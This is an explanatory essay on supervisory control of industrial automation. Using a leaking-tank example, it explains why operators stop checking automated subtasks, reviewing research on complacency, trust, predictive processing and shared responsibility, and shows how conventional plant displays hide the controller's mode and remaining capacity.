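# Why operators do not supervise subtasks they believe the automation handles, and how opaque systems contribute

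## What supervising an automated subtask involves, and how it fails

Power plants, airliners and many cars run partly under automatic control, while a person supervises and remains responsible for the result. Researchers in human factors, who study how people and equipment work together, call that person's job supervisory control. Sometimes the supervisor does not check one subtask because she believes the automation handles it entirely, even though she fully understands the situation. This lapse is easy to confuse with inattention or misunderstanding, but it requires a different remedy.

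The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with managing staff, according to Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the record of a US National Research Council workshop. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense of supervisory control, a computer takes the subordinates' place. It repeatedly measures the process and acts on it without waiting for the person, who starts it and adjusts it occasionally. *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council's study of air traffic control, defined automation as a device or system that does all or part of what a human operator used to do.

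### A tank and its supervisor

Suppose a plant draws 10 litres of water a second from a tank, and an inlet valve that can pass 20 litres a second refills the tank. A controller (a device or program that acts on a process to hold a quantity at a chosen value, called the setpoint) reads the tank's level and adjusts the valve. It opens the valve further when the level drops below the setpoint and closes it a little when the level rises above it. This is classic feedback control, in which the difference between a reference setting and a measurement drives the correction. According to the National Research Council, the flyball governor on the steam engine was probably the first such device. When the level is at the setpoint, the tank holds 18,000 litres and the valve is half open. An operator in the control room is responsible for the whole plant, including the tank, so holding the level is an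 automated subtask of her job.

What does she have to do about it? Sheridan and Hennessy describe a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Sheridan, in *Automation*, makes diagnosis a step of its own. For a single controller that is already running, the work comes down to four things:

- Know the controller's goal. That means the setpoint, and also the mode, the state of the automation that determines which goals it pursues.
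- Check that the level matches the goal.
- Judge whether the controller can keep it there.
- Step in if it can't, by working the valve by hand, opening another supply or cutting the draw downstream.

Knowing the goal is trivial for a tank with one fixed setpoint but harder in batch processes, where the correct values change during the run. The psychologist Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that monitoring such processes takes special training or special displays.

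Even in the tank example, it is hard to judge whether the controller can cope. Suppose the tank springs a leak that grows by one litre a second every hour. The controller compensates by opening the valve, which is three-quarters open after five hours and fully open after ten. Throughout that time the water level stays at or very near where it should be. The tank then starts to lose water, slowly at first, and is empty a little over three hours later. An alarm set at half the normal volume would sound about 55 minutes before the tank is empty.

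Because the tank's controller is working properly, a supervisor who reads only the level sees nothing wrong for ten hours. One who reads the valve opening, and knows that half open is normal, could catch the leak in the first few hours. Bainbridge called this "camouflage" because automatic control counteracts the change in a variable, which hides the trend until it is beyond control. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) still lists camouflage among the ways automation fails, along with the case where a component breaks and the automation, unable to detect the fault, keeps controlling to its usual targets.

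### The failure, in three conditions

Now let the supervisor see all of this. She notices the valve creeping open, works out that water is escaping, and could tell a colleague roughly when the valve will run out of travel. She does nothing, because the level is the controller's business. Three conditions define the failure:

- The person grasps the situation.
- She believes the automation is fully responsible for the subtask, so that noticing and correcting trouble there falls to the machine.
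- For that reason, she does not check or act.

An operator may plausibly stop checking a valve she believes the controller handles if the controller has held the level for two years, she has thirty other loops to mind, and nobody has told her whose job the valve is. Bainbridge cites a warning from Enstrom and Rouse that people need to be told which tasks the computer has taken on and how it does them. Otherwise, she adds, they run into the same trouble as a team whose members haven't agreed who does what. Sheridan also lists "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the forms of alienation that automation can bring. These warnings come from experienced people, but they don't show how often the problem occurs.

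In other lapses, an observer would also see the tank run dry and the supervisor do nothing. A useful way to tell the lapses apart is to ask what single piece of information would have made her act.

A supervisor who misses a valve reading because she is dealing with a tripped pump across the plant has had a lapse of attention. Hearing "The valve is at 90 percent" would have been enough to make her act, so her case falls outside the definition. The case is harder to classify if she stopped looking months ago because she thought the level wasn't hers to watch. Her belief led to the failure, but on the day of the leak she doesn't know there is one. Read strictly, the definition covers her only at the earlier point, when she knew the level mattered and decided to leave it alone.

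A supervisor who mistakes the mode is a different case. Suppose a technician has left the controller in manual, with the valve fixed half open, and the supervisor thinks it is in automatic. She may understand correctly who is responsible for what, but she is wrong about the state of the equipment. If someone had told her the controller was in manual, she would have acted at once.

The operator may instead have accepted wrong advice. Suppose a diagnostic program attributes the odd valve reading to a faulty sensor and recommends no action, and she agrees. She did check, and would have acted on a correct diagnosis. But if she took the program's output on faith because she thought the program fully handled diagnosis, the defined failure has occurred one level up, with diagnosis as the neglected subtask.

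The last case is the most troublesome for the definition. A dosing line has a fail-safe valve, meaning that a spring closes it whenever it loses power, and closed is the safe position. The supervisor understands the line, believes the valve needs no supervision, and never checks it. All three conditions hold, yet she has done nothing wrong. The conditions therefore describe a pattern of belief and conduct that is a failure only where the belief is false, that is, where the person still has checking to do. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) treats letting fail-safe automation run invisibly in the background as a reasonable design aim, since it frees the operator for other work.

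Whether a check is worthwhile can partly be calculated. Let *p* be the chance that checking will catch trouble the supervisor can still correct, *L* the loss she would avert, and *c* the loss from taking her attention off something else. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Complacency means checking automation less often than its risk warrants, so identifying it requires a standard of this kind. Without one, the judgment that a supervisor should have looked is often hindsight. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies a standard for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention and comparing what participants did with the best available strategy.

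### Understanding the process and misjudging the automation

"Grasps the situation" usually means having situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1995. IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness* lists its three levels as perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean and projecting their likely future status. For the tank, five hours into the leak, perception is reading 75 percent on the valve. Comprehension is realising that more water is going in than the plant is drawing, so some must be escaping. Projection is foreseeing that the valve will hit its stop in about five hours.

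A supervisor can understand all of this about the water and still be wrong about the controller. For example, they may wrongly believe that it will open a second supply when the valve reaches its limit, or that it will sound an alarm in good time. Skraaning's list has a separate category for such errors, in which operators misunderstand the automation's logic or misinterpret its goals, capabilities or effects.

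The reverse happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, when operators erred by intervening rather than by leaving a subtask to the automation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control*, an indicator led them to believe that the system held too much water when it held too little, so they turned off the emergency makeup pumps.

It seems better to use "situation" only for the process and its hazards, and to count beliefs about the automation separately. Endsley's definition doesn't rule out including the controller in the situation, which would make a wrong forecast of its behaviour a lapse of projection. But then, by definition, nobody could understand the situation and still misjudge the automation, and whether that happens is worth investigating. A belief about responsibility also isn't quite a forecast. The supervisor may correctly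 predict that the valve will hit its stop and still believe that dealing with it is somebody else's job.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper is the best-known account of why this kind of work goes badly. Designers, she wrote, may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him from the system. They leave him the tasks they could not think how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the automation, which people do poorly. She cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and the tank's leak takes thirteen hours to do its damage.

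Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Plants can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the controller is there because it does the job better than the person, and no human can check in real time a computer that weighs more factors, faster. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If she has to take over, she also starts without a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get that feel.

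In 2017 Strauch, in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, counted some 1,800 scholarly works citing the original paper and judged that the problems it described were still unresolved. Citations measure influence, but the paper is an argument built on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. At least one attempt to find the expected harm did not find it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, re-examined a 2009 study at the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian research programme with a simulated nuclear control room. Automation took the plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators supported it when system failures occurred. The researchers expected crews to lose track of the process. Screening found 17 probable instances, but after experts reviewed them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses of performance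 were absent. The study was exploratory and the automation was new to the operators, which may have kept them alert. Still, the result is a reason not to treat poor monitoring as inevitable.

### Belief, attention and display

Bainbridge's paper also fails to separate three problems. The half-hour limit concerns what a person attends to, the warning about unallocated responsibility concerns what a person believes, and camouflage concerns what a person can learn from the display. If the screen shows the level but not the valve opening, even a diligent supervisor cannot see the leak there until after hour ten. Such omissions are a form of opacity, the absence of the automation's goals, means, activity or limits from what the supervisor can see. Bainbridge suggested displaying target values, but she also pointed out that an operator will not watch the screen if the control almost never fails.

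Sheridan and Hennessy observed that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how trustworthy it is, and that operators who lack trust may spend much more time checking low-level functions. Operators' beliefs about the system therefore affect what they pay attention to, and the display influences those beliefs. That influence may well grow. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, expect operators of new reactor designs to have few physical cues to abnormal conditions and to rely entirely on how clearly their screens show the state of the plant.

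Each of the three needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can study belief by asking people whose job they thought the subtask was, or by varying what they tell participants beforehand. Eye tracking gives a fair idea of attention. The cleanest way to test the display is to change it and see whether performance changes. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) did this with licensed operators in a nuclear simulator. A computer log showing that the supervisor never opened the tank's page is weak evidence by comparison, because she may have thought the tank wasn't hers to watch, been busy with something else, or known from experience that the page shows only the level.

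## Theories of why people stop checking automation

An operator who never opens the tank's page may be using her time sensibly, since checking takes effort, almost never finds a problem, and takes her away from other work. Researchers also attribute such neglect to complacency, misplaced trust, the way the brain processes what it already expects, and a weaker sense of responsibility when two parties share a job. These explanations overlap considerably, but they imply different ways to get her to check again, and only some of them explain why a person might see a problem and do nothing about it.

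### The price of a look

To put numbers on the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, it helps to divide the chance of catching correctable trouble into two parts. Let *p* now be the chance that the automation has failed without announcing it, and *q* the chance that a check catches the failure in time. With *L* and *c* as before, a check pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

The following figures for the tank are invented. At any given check, the chance of an unannounced failure is 1 in 10,000, and a check catches 80 percent of such failures in time. Losing the tank would take 50,000 minutes (about 830 hours) of staff time to repair and restart, and a check takes one minute. The expected saving from a check is 1/10,000 × 0.8 × 50,000 = 4 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes, so she should check. If she believes the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000, she will calculate a saving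 of only 0.4 minutes, and on that estimate she should not check.

Checking breaks even at an unannounced failure rate of 1 in 40,000, but an operator can't learn from experience whether the actual rate is higher or lower. If she makes a thousand checks a year, she would meet such a failure about once in ten years at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and about once in a hundred years at 1 in 100,000.

On a page that omits the valve opening, *q* might be only 0.1. The saving then drops to half a minute, so ignoring that page is reasonable and the fault lies with the screen. Being busy raises *c*. If a minute spent on the tank delays something worth five minutes elsewhere, a saving of four minutes no longer justifies the check. Watching is also more tiring than it looks. Grier et al. (2003) note that people in then-recent studies rated long, tedious watches as a substantial mental burden, whereas researchers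 had previously blamed the decline in detections during such watches on too little to do.

Safety practitioners reason similarly. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones in which the operator weighs a lighter workload against the perceived risk of a failure. Innes-Jones wanted investigators to ask whether a person had failed to perceive the risk or had perceived it and accepted it. In the tank example, an operator who failed to perceive the risk has the wrong value for *p*, while one who accepted it may have every value right.

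In the formula, *p* is the product of how often the controller gets into difficulty and how often it then neither copes nor raises an alarm. Suppose the controller is in difficulty at one check in 100, and copes or raises an alarm in 99 of every 100 such cases. Then *p* is 1/100 × 1/100, the 1 in 10,000 used above. An operator who thinks the controller copes or raises an alarm in 999 of every 1,000 cases estimates *p* at 1 in 100,000 and stops checking. An operator who thinks it always does so sets *p* to zero, however often they believe the controller gets into difficulty.

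This makes it possible to tell the two beliefs apart. An operator who thinks failures are rare should check more when the stakes rise. If losing the tank cost ten times as much, her 0.4 minutes would become 4. An operator who thinks the automation handles its own failures should not change her behaviour, because she sees no chance of a loss, whatever its size.

### Complacency and its missing yardstick

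Researchers use "complacency" to mean checking automation too seldom for the risk, without implying the moral fault the word suggests in everyday use. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, add that the usual definition also requires performance to fail as a result. They cite an experiment in which operators with several tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. Reliability made no difference when operators had a single task.

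If operators stop checking because other work competes for their attention, they should start again when that work is removed, whatever they think of the controller. The cost account predicts nearly the same thing, because less work lowers *c*. Changing the stakes is a better test, because an operator who is weighing *c* against the possible loss should check more when that loss is larger, while one whose attention has drifted out of habit may not.

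Operators can also drift into checking less without deliberately weighing the choice. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of the links between them. The model reproduces the decline in monitoring, the effects of task complexity and varying reliability, and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. Nothing in such a network needs to correspond to a belief about who is responsible for a subtask, so these findings alone cannot show that people hold one.

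Moray and Inagaki objected to the concept of complacency in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator" for missing signals when the fault may lie in poor system design. They also argued that calling an operator complacent requires a standard for how often to check. Without one, the reasoning is circular, because the missed failure is the only evidence of the complacency that is supposed to explain it.

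The tank example shows why the standard matters. An operator who would recognise a valve opening of 60 percent as abnormal can detect the leak with a single look at any time in the eight hours between the second and the tenth. Checking every eight hours catches every leak of this kind, so checking every ten minutes would catch no more. If instead the inlet valve jams shut when the low-level alarm is also dead, the tank empties in half an hour without warning. An operator who checks every eight hours has at best a one in sixteen chance of looking during that half-hour, so she will almost certainly miss the failure. Her schedule was still the right one if such double failures are rare enough.

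One reply is to measure checking directly and compare it with what the task requires. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which a program diagnoses faults for the operator. Verifying most diagnoses takes two to four specific readings, each hidden until the operator clicks on it, so researchers can count the necessary checks a participant skipped even when the diagnosis was correct. In earlier studies with this task, people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had generally not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who opened every necessary reading still accepted it.

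That answers the charge of circularity, at least for diagnosis. Continuous monitoring is harder because someone must first work out how often operators should look. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* found that the best strategy in its flight simulation was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the simple rule above, reliability largely determines *p*. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient with time. Growing neglect should have made them less efficient, and the paper concluded that complacency did not explain their poor monitoring.

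In most plants, nobody has done this arithmetic, but people use the word "complacency" anyway. Aerossurance recounts a near miss near Doncaster in May 2015, in which railway workers walked back along a line while trains were still running. The team agreed that complacency was a factor. They had made the same walk earlier without incident and assumed it would be fine after lunch, which explains their mistake better than the word "complacency" does. No automation was involved, but operators can likewise assume that a controller will work because it has worked before.

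### Trust, and how well it fits

Trust, the supervisor's expectation that the automation will do what the situation requires, is one explanation for a mistaken *p*. Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides how far people rely on automation when the system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, to understand fully. The operator cannot inspect the controller's program, so she relies on something like the controller's reputation.

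The standard of calibrated trust dates from a 1987 paper by Muir. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes trust as calibrated when it exactly matches what the system can do and how it performs. For example, an operator who believes a system fails 1 in 100,000 times when it actually fails 1 in 10,000 times trusts it too much. Excessive trust leads to misuse, meaning reliance that the automation doesn't warrant, while too little leads to disuse, where people reject automation that could have helped them. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree. A supervisor might, for example, go from checking hourly to checking once a shift.

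Calibration alone would not protect the tank. Lee and See also distinguish resolution, how finely trust varies with capability, from specificity, how closely trust is tied to a particular component or time. An operator may be right to trust the controller to hold the level on an ordinary day. But if two years of good level control lead her to trust it to find leaks too, which it was never built to do, her trust lacks specificity.

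If people learn from experience how much to trust automation, operators should check it less as their trust grows, and experiencing a failure should change both their trust and their checking. Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment that failures of the diagnostic program had stronger effects than a run of correct diagnoses. This fits the theory and also suggests that people learn more from failures than from successes, so operators whose automation has never failed lack the more instructive experience.

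Trust is a poor measure of how much people check automation. Merritt and colleagues point out that other work can distract people even from a system they don't trust much. They asked 475 online respondents how often they would monitor automation in various imagined situations. Of their two new attitude scales, only the one about monitoring was related to the answers, with a correlation of −0.42. It also added predictive power beyond everything else they measured, including a general tendency to trust machines. Answers about imagined behaviour are weak evidence about control rooms, but they do suggest that what a supervisor thinks about her duty to watch the machine matters, as well as whether she trusts it.

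People may also leave automation unchecked even when they have little trust in it. A supervisor may think a tank's controller is mediocre but believe that monitoring it is the instrument technician's job. Making her trust in the controller more accurate would then not lead her to check the tank.

### Nothing unexpected, so nothing to do

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) starts from predictive processing, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and reacts to errors in its predictions rather than to the input itself. According to the theory, a person can eliminate an error by revising the prediction or by acting to make the world match it. Predictions also vary in precision, roughly how certain the brain is of them, and errors matter more when they contradict a confident prediction.

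Engström and colleagues' clearest example is a real near-crash. A driver closes fast on a truck that is about to leave the road. The truck grows larger in her view, which normally makes drivers brake, but she keeps her speed, presumably because she expects it to be gone by the time she gets there. What she sees matches that expectation until another vehicle blocks the truck's exit, and then she has to brake or swerve. Engström and colleagues think she was neither slow nor distracted, although an investigator who measured her reaction time from the first sign of danger would conclude that she was one or the other. They inferred her expectation from the driving record.

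The same reasoning applies to the tank. A working controller moves the valve, so an operator who has watched it open and close for two years may see nothing unexpected in a reading of 75 percent. The first surprise comes after hour ten, when the level starts to fall.

In this theory, checking is what Engström and colleagues call an epistemic action, one that people take to reduce uncertainty, like a glance in the mirror before overtaking. Years of success make a driver more certain that the car will keep itself safely on the road. If she is already certain, monitoring has no uncertainty left to reduce, and she stops feeling any need for it without having to weigh whether it is worth the effort.

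The result can be selective, as a case from Finland and Sweden shows. Drivers turning right at junctions had learned that other road users came from the left, so they looked left. In the 1990s, two-way cycle lanes became common and cyclists began arriving from the right. Summala and Räsänen observed that drivers scanned too little in that direction, and some hit cyclists. These drivers still paid attention to the junction but omitted the one check that had never been useful before.

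Engström and colleagues distinguish several ways that automation can surprise a confident driver. She may expect the wrong thing, or she may be right about what usually happens but too sure of it, like a driver who relies on automatic steering in snow after rarely using it in those conditions. Her expectation and her confidence may also both be reasonable, but a technical failure occurs that almost never happens. In this last case the driver has made no error of judgment, which is close to Moray and Inagaki's earlier argument.

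Uncertainty makes people check more. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, the number of crashes fell significantly, although many people had expected it to rise. It took two years to return to its old level. Engström and colleagues interpret this as a loss of confidence that made drivers more careful until their expectations had settled again. If they are right, a new controller or a redesigned screen should make operators start checking again for a while, even if the machine is no more likely to fail. Researchers who test a new display for only an afternoon could therefore mistake the effect of novelty for the effect of a better design.

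The theory also predicts that the size of a warning sign should matter less than whether it contradicts what the supervisor expects. Seeing the automation near its limits, or seeing a display that shows it approaching them, should help more than an instruction to stay alert. However, the theory is hard to disprove, because almost any failure to act can be explained afterwards by a confident prediction. *Great expectations* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiment. Computational versions of the theory are easier to prove wrong. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* presents one for how drivers choose and time manoeuvres, and cites earlier work that models how drivers respond to failures of driving automation.

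### Sharing the job with a machine

People often put less effort into a task when they work in a team than when they work alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* gives two reasons to expect social loafing when two people inspect the same items one after the other. Each person's contribution is harder to evaluate, and it is redundant because the other person does the same work.

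People may loaf when they share a task with a machine, putting in less effort as they sometimes do with human teammates. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had people search circuit boards for manufacturing defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had already inspected. Those paired with the robot still searched nearly the whole board, but they found fewer of the defects the robot had missed, a problem that would have been hard to detect from a log of where they looked. Loafing could explain this, but so could trust, because these people had also watched the robot do good work.

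Making the supervisor accountable could show whether she stopped checking because she was loafing or because she trusted the controller. If she was loafing, having her sign for each valve reading should restore her effort, even though the controller's reliability and her trust in it haven't changed. Signing should have much less effect if the cause is trust. Given Bainbridge's warning about logs, the test would have to measure whether she caught a fault as well as whether she signed.

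A related idea concerns the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world, which psychologists link to feelings of responsibility. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which participants had to avoid another aircraft. The automation first chose the heading, then also set it, and finally carried out the whole procedure. At each step, participants reported a weaker feeling of having performed the manoeuvre themselves.

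Ueda and colleagues found a less steady decline. Their participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a computer, without their knowledge, removed some share of the error. People felt more in control with moderate help than with none, and the feeling began to weaken only when the computer did more than 90 percent of the correcting. A little real involvement may therefore be enough to preserve the feeling. But feeling in charge of a task that the machine mostly performs doesn't obviously make a supervisor safer. The trials lasted under 17 seconds and did not test whether participants could notice a fault. It is plausible that people who feel less in control check less, but these experiments did not test that either.

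Some evidence suggests that feeling superfluous can also make people intervene too much, rather than withdraw. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*, cites a laboratory experiment in which people working with far superior automation felt they were contributing too little and may have stepped in more often than they needed to. The review also reports that people who see automation as more capable than themselves tend to blame it for failures without recognising their own responsibility, especially at higher degrees of automation.

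### Looking at the problem and doing nothing

Competition for attention explains why a supervisor looks away. The theory can be stretched to cover a supervisor who looks at a reading without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues list this "looking-but-not-seeing" as one way people come to follow a wrong diagnosis, alongside skipping the check. In both cases, the supervisor doesn't realize, for example, that a tank is leaking. Loafing, as researchers have measured it in experiments, is also a failure to notice, because people who loaf search less well.

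The effort of checking has the same limit as an explanation. An operator who has seen the valve creeping open has already checked, and only has to decide whether to act. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that a one-minute telephone call to the maintenance crew prevents the 50,000-minute loss 80 percent of the time. Even if she thinks the controller will handle the leak 999 times in 1,000, the call saves an expected 1/1,000 × 0.8 × 50,000 = 40 minutes. Not calling makes sense only if she puts the chance that the controller will fail to handle it below 1 in 40,000. The effort of checking can therefore explain why she never opens a page, but it hardly explains why she ignores a leak she has seen, unless she is all but certain that the automation will deal with it.

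Trust can supply that certainty. The remaining route on Manzey and colleagues' list is active discounting, in which the operator has information that contradicts the machine but follows the machine anyway. The prediction account also applies to operators who are watching, as long as events roughly match their expectations. It likely explains the behavior of the drivers in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), who watched the threat with their hands on the wheel and still predicted wrongly.

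Both accounts apply only if the operator is wrong about what the machine will do. But an operator who thinks the tank is someone else's responsibility can predict everything correctly and still leave it alone. Theories of shared work come closest to describing this operator, but their experiments mostly measure effort and feelings of control, and ignoring a fault one has already found goes beyond a change in either.

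An experimenter could test these explanations by telling each supervisor one fact halfway through the leak and varying which fact it is. Supervisors whose attention was elsewhere should act once they hear the valve reading. Those who expected the controller to cope should act when told that it has no second supply to open. If supervisors act only when told that the tank is theirs to watch, the cause was their belief about whose job it was.

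## What standard displays show and leave out about automation

Outside an experiment, a supervisor gets most of her information from a screen. A typical process plant screen may show the valve reading, but it is less likely to show that the controller has no second supply, and even less likely to show who or what is responsible for the tank.

### The mimic display

A mimic display shows a diagram of the plant's pipes, pumps and valves with their current readings. On a mimic of a tank, a blue line with an arrowhead might run from a supply pump through the inlet valve, with the level shown as a number beside the tank. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews control-room designs against its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, and the 2020 edition recommends mimics as the format for examining how a system's components relate to each other.

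The standard display format comes from engineering drawings. Øwre (2003), looking back over some 25 years of computer-based process control, wrote that early displays followed the layout of the process and usually took their information from its piping and instrumentation diagrams. Such a diagram can show where a controller is but not what it is doing, because that changes from minute to minute. A designer who copies the diagram onto a screen and adds live readings for the equipment may never think to add any for the controller.

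For the tank, a mimic of this kind would usually leave out:

- the setpoint, for example a level of 50 percent
- the active mode, automatic or manual
- the goal that the level serves, such as an uninterrupted supply to the plant downstream
- the means in use, here the inlet valve rather than a reserve pump
- the remaining capacity, or how much further the controller can raise the inflow
- the conditions under which the controller stops controlling, and what happens then

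The word "usually" is based on design guidance here, because a count of real screens would be better evidence but is hard to find. The NRC's nine guidelines for mimics and diagrams cover things like labels, arrows, colours and crossing lines. None of them mentions a setpoint, a mode or a controller, but other parts of the document do. When an operator enters a new setpoint, the NRC suggests showing the current one, along with the actual value, the normal operating limits and the alarm limits. Where a system can change mode by itself, the NRC wants the operator to see the current mode, the points at which it changes, the limits on actions and when a person must take over. The document also has a separate chapter on automation. A designer who worked through the whole document would probably cover most of the list, but one who consulted only the guidelines on mimics could miss all of it.

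Guidance on automation displays also came too late for the designers of older control rooms. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, drew up review guidelines for the NRC's staff and found little on the subject in most human factors standards. They named one exception, the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation. Under the FAA's 2003 design standard, an automated system should keep the user informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation.

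### Where a controller belongs

Control theory, the engineering study of feedback, separates elements that a mimic omits or merges: the process (the tank and its water), the quantity to hold steady (the level), the setpoint, the controller, the command that goes to the valve, and the disturbances that push the level off course, such as a leak. The better the controller works, the less the level moves and the more closely the command follows the disturbance, which is why the earlier leak showed in the valve opening hours before it showed in the level.

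*Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces* (Jamieson and Vicente, 2005) proposes control-theoretic distinctions that designers and researchers should maintain, and shows that automation interfaces in some nuclear plants did not maintain them. The nuclear plant examples show that the fault occurs in practice, but not how common it is. The paper's title lists the human, the automation and the plant separately, whereas a mimic display shows only the plant.

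They also applied the framework to modes. O'Hara and colleagues, citing them, define modes as mutually exclusive sets of behaviour, each relating the automation's inputs to its responses. Their example is a navigation device that can plan different routes to the same address for a driver and a pedestrian, because one-way streets constrain only the driver. For the tank, a drop in level increases inflow in automatic mode but triggers no response in manual. While the level is steady, the two modes look the same, so an operator can't tell which is active by watching the water.

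The engineers Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed work domain analysis, which maps what a system has to achieve and the means available for achieving it, whether people or automation do the work. Its main tool is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at several levels, from its purposes at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. The levels above a function show why it is there, and the levels below show how the system carries it out. In the tank example, the purpose is an uninterrupted water supply, which requires the water entering the tank to balance the water leaving it. For that, something has to feed the tank, and the pump and inlet valve do so.

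As Vicente defines it, this hierarchy describes only the domain in which a person or a machine might act, so it leaves out the operator and all automation, including the controller. Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, found this too strict for modern vehicles. An engineer designing a cruise control has to take the car's computerised engine control as given, much like the engine itself. Amelink therefore counted such "fixed" automation as part of the domain and excluded only the automation still to be designed. By that standard, the hierarchy would include a small built-in device that holds the tank's valve at the commanded opening, but not the level controller or the operator.

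A display based on the hierarchy alone would show the balance of water in, out and stored, which is enough to reveal a leak. It would also show what the level is for, which control theory does not cover. But it would not show the controller's mode or how much capacity remains, so a designer needs both analyses to cover the list.

Neither analysis requires the operator to follow the controller's program. Amelink borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant whose path across a beach looks complicated until the observer sees the shape of the sand. Someone who knows where the ant is going and what is in its way can make sense of the path without knowing how the ant works. Likewise, an operator who knows the setpoint and the limit on inflow can predict most of what a working controller will do. These predictions are less reliable when the controller is broken, and Amelink explicitly assumes that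 it works. He also found the method harder to apply to real automation. When he mapped an automatic flight control system onto a single hierarchy, the result was so cluttered that he had to split it into nested levels, one for each control problem. He did not test his theoretical argument in an experiment.

### A leak on two screens

The following figures are an illustration, for a smaller tank than the earlier one. It holds 6,000 litres when full, the plant draws 100 litres a minute from it, and the setpoint is 50 percent. The supply can deliver at most 140 litres a minute. A leak starts at zero, grows by 10 litres a minute every hour, and stops growing when it reaches 50. Each minute, the volume of water in the tank changes by

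inflow − demand − leak

The controller keeps the change in the tank's volume at zero by raising the inflow, which it can do until the leak reaches 40 litres a minute. At a leak of 50, the inflow is at its limit of 140 and the change is 140 − 100 − 50 = −10, so the tank loses 10 litres a minute. Screen A shows only the level, while Screen B also shows the setpoint, the inflow and the inflow's limit.

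| Hours since the leak began | Leak (litres a minute) | Level (screens A and B) | Inflow, limit 140 (screen B only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 120 |
| 4 | 40 | 50% | 140 |
| 5 | 50 | 45% | 140 |
| 7 | 50 | 25% | 140 |

With screen A, the operator sees nothing unusual for four hours. At hour five the level is slightly low, which she might attribute to a busy morning. An alarm set at 25 percent sounds at hour seven, when the tank has two and a half hours of water left. With screen B, she can see at hour two that the controller has used half of its spare 40 litres a minute and, at this rate, will use the rest by hour four. This gives her five more hours to find the leak than the alarm would. The setpoint becomes useful at hour five, because without it she could mistake 45 percent for a new target chosen by someone on the last shift.

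Screen B also has gaps. An inflow of 120 litres a minute could mean that there is a leak of 20 or that the plant is drawing 120, and she needs to know the demand to tell which. She can judge how close the controller is to its limit without knowing the demand, because the spare capacity is 20 litres a minute in both cases.

A reading of 50 percent on screen A fits at least five states of the automation. The controller may have all, half or none of its spare capacity left. It may also be in manual, or have failed, with the valve left at an opening that passes 100 litres a minute. Screen B distinguishes the first three states, but it can't distinguish a working controller with no leak from one that is in manual or has failed, because the inflow is 100 litres a minute in all three cases. To tell these apart, the operator needs a mode indication and some sign that the controller is working.

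### From opacity to belief

These ambiguities are the basis of an argument that opacity keeps a false responsibility belief alive:

1. On a display like screen A, one state of the process fits several states of the automation.
2. A supervisor can therefore understand the process without knowing what state the automation is in.
3. A false belief about the automation lasts until she meets something that contradicts it.
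4. If nothing on the display contradicts it in time, understanding the process will not correct the belief, and she has no reason to start checking.

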